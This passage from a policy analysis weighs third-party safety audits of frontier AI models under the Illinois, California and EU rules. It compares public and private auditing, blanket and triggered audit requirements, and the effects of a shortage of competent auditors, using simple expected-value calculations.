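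The Illinois audit needs a different comparison because it reviews a developer's practices each year and doesn't flag or pass a model. Its main use before a release is to show how far to trust the developer's own tests. Suppose a company's internal test is as good as the one in the example if the company runs it properly, and otherwise passes everything. At a prior of 10 per cent, someone who sees an even chance that the company runs the test properly should put the probability of danger after a pass at 6.6 per cent, which is too high for release. If a good audit raised the chance of a properly run test to 80 per cent, the probability of danger after the same pass would fall to 4.2 per cent, which could change the release decision.

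The highest fine for a first violation is $1 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a light audit would cost less than that and a moderate one at least that much. A company that cared only about money might therefore risk a first fine instead of paying for a thorough audit, though later fines can be three times as high. Most large companies would probably comply anyway, to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit.

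### Who audits in other industries

Illinois leaves the audit to private firms, and the developer chooses the firm. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine auditing regimes to see when governments conduct audits themselves. Eight were American and covered aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities products, and cyber security in nuclear plants, the power grid and government contractors. The ninth was the EU's system for large online platforms.

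Stein and colleagues rated each industry as high, medium or low on several features, using whatever numbers they could find. To measure uncertainty about risks, for example, they used the length of the international standards and the share still under development. For the rarity of auditors' skills they used salaries, and for market concentration an index that rises as fewer firms share the sales. They then averaged four of the features into a measure called "criticality":

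- the possible harm to outsiders
- uncertainty about the risks
- the cost of checking a company's claims
- the sensitivity of the information that auditors see

Finally, they ranked the industries by criticality and market concentration, and compared these rankings with how much of the auditing was done by public bodies. Auditing included designing the audits, collecting and judging the evidence, and supervising other auditors.

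Governments took a larger role in auditing where the systems were highly critical and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in every step. They have a similar role in cyber security at nuclear plants, because an attack could be catastrophic and the information is restricted. At the other extreme, private auditors collect and judge the evidence for radio devices, and the public body checks the auditors, because there are far too many devices for a government to test and a faulty one does limited harm.

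Applying this reasoning to AI, Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in tests that need deep access to a model or concern critical risks such as national security. Private auditors, under public supervision, could review governance and security and run simpler tests that need only a model's answers. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. Public bodies in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for their part of this work, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep such people.

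The study describes who does the auditing but doesn't measure whether the audits work. With nine cases and rough substitutes, it can't show that public auditors make an industry safer, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that politics and history also shaped these arrangements. Its reasoning is still useful for judging the new laws. Private reviews of a company's practices, as in Illinois, fit its advice fairly well, but the Illinois Act sets up no public body to supervise the auditors. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the study recommends a much larger public role than any of the American laws provides.

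### Should every release need an audit?

Some people want a blanket requirement for developers to commission outside audits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, because companies now have "all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

If the law set a minimum testing period, evaluators wouldn't have to bargain for it. For its test of OpenAI's Astra model, SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five working days, although at least 20 are often necessary according to the voluntary standard SecureBio follows. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said evaluators often have just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

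The Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on the Illinois and California laws, compares AI audits to financial audits. Investors can trust published accounts because every large company must have them audited. A requirement that applied to everyone would also be simple to enforce, and no developer could avoid it by describing a major release as a minor one. Steady demand would let auditing firms hire and train staff, which is hard when each contract depends on a developer's goodwill.

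The comparison with accounting has limits, however. Accountants have long-established standards and can check a company's books against its bank statements. The Transparency Coalition itself says AI has only one generally recognised framework for managing risks, which is voluntary and under revision.

Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors. She predicted that a register without such standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to have an audit, so her argument applies even more strongly to a bill that does. The best reply is that SB 813 orders the state to develop criteria for auditors. But these may not be ready until 2028, and auditors will need practice with them before anyone knows whether they are any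 good.

A blanket rule can also encourage superficial compliance. Under the Illinois law, a developer that promises little in its plan can easily comply, and its audit report may look better than a more ambitious competitor's. The law could reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements for the plan, such as outside testing before any release that crosses a danger threshold.

A blanket audit requirement would burden small companies most. A $600,000 audit costs 0.12 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 12 per cent for one that earns $5 million. Exempting small companies would remove this burden, but it would also exempt their dangerous models. A shared fund that paid for audits would relieve small companies without exempting those models.

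Much of the dispute is over how many releases are harmless and how easily developers could disguise the harmful ones. Suppose developers plan 100 releases in a year and would test none of them if the law allowed it. The errors, costs and losses are the same as in the running example.

| Type of release | Number | Prior | Gain to society from each audit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update | 80 | 0.5% | −4.35 | −348 |
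| New model | 15 | 2% | 18.6 | 279 |
| Major advance | 5 | 10% | 141 | 705 |

Auditing every release is worth 636, much better than auditing none. Auditing only the 20 riskier releases is worth 984, because it avoids false alarms and delays on minor updates. But this selective rule works only if the regulator can tell which releases are risky. It would still be slightly better than auditing everything if developers passed off two of the five major advances as minor updates, but with three, its value would fall to 561 and auditing everything would be better.

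### Triggers a regulator could use instead

A selective rule needs triggers that follow the probability of danger, the size of the loss and the chance of undoing a mistake. A regulator could require an audit before release if:

- a model scores well above any audited model on a cheap standard test, which makes an unknown danger more likely
- it shows signs of skills that could cause a catastrophe, such as helping to make biological weapons
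- the developer plans to publish the weights, or to give many more people access
- an incident or a new method of attack casts doubt on an earlier result

The Illinois law already requires developers to define levels of dangerous capability and to explain how they decide that a change to a model is substantial. A regulator could require an audit when a model reaches one of those levels or changes substantially, but it would have to set the levels itself, or at least approve them. Otherwise a developer could avoid audits by setting its levels too high.

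Random checks would make it riskier for developers to disguise major releases as minor ones. If the regulator audited a tenth of the releases that developers call minor, the expected cost in the example would be about 35 a year, far less than the 348 lost by auditing them all. A developer that bears 5 per cent of the loss gains 3.4 by avoiding an audit of a major advance. If it faced a one in ten chance of a check that would expose the disguise, the fine would have to exceed about 31 to deter it. If the unit is a million dollars, that is ten times the highest fine in Illinois.

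The rule also needs an upper limit, because allowing the release of every system that passes would be too lenient for systems above the testing range. A regulator avoids this problem if it can refuse permission after seeing the result, as in the two-step policy described earlier. Of the rules in the table, only the European one comes close to giving a regulator this power, by letting the Commission recall a model.

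### When there are too few auditors

Even a well-designed audit requirement fails if no competent auditor is available. Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, a non-profit that has campaigned for independent verification, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. The shortage is worse within each subject. A single biology team that spends four weeks on each test can finish about 12 a year. Six developers that each released a major model every two months would need 36 tests a year.

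A mandate that ignores this limit can do more harm than good. Suppose competent auditors can handle only 20 of the 100 releases in the example. Weak firms audit the other 80 at the same price and pass everything, and chance determines which releases get competent auditors. The programme would be worth about −33, slightly worse than no audits. If the 20 competent audits went to the 20 riskiest releases, they would be worth the full 984.

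The regulator should first estimate how many good audits are possible, then set its triggers so that no more releases than that need one. If too many releases qualify, it can start with those where an audit prevents the most expected loss per week of auditor time. Less risky releases could have a less extensive check, such as an outside review of the developer's own tests.

The European exception waives the audit for developers that can't find an evaluator. This is sensible when danger is unlikely, because the harm from a long delay then outweighs the benefit of the audit. But when the prior probability of danger is 5 per cent, even a wait of several months is worthwhile in the running example. Releasing the model untested because every auditor is busy this month would then be a serious mistake. The exception would work better if it applied only below a set level of risk. It also gives developers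 a reason to search half-heartedly, which a regulator could discourage by keeping a list of available evaluators and their dates.

Governments can save auditors' time by avoiding duplicate audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. If several states each required their own audit, the same few auditors would examine the same company repeatedly. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule that has equivalent audit requirements, and SB 813 tells California's agency to accept, where practicable, reports that auditors wrote for similar purposes. Neither is yet an agreement to recognise another state's audits, but the three frontier laws are similar enough to make that feasible. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the laws' common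 framework as the basis of a de facto national standard.

Illinois developers need their first auditors in 2028, a year before California's register has to open. The Illinois Act requires only "demonstrated competence" and does not specify who will judge it. Few companies are large enough to need these audits, so there are probably enough auditors to do them. Extending the requirement to tests of every major model would take many more people. A regulator could expand it in steps, adding releases only as fast as new teams show that they can find planted dangers in trials.
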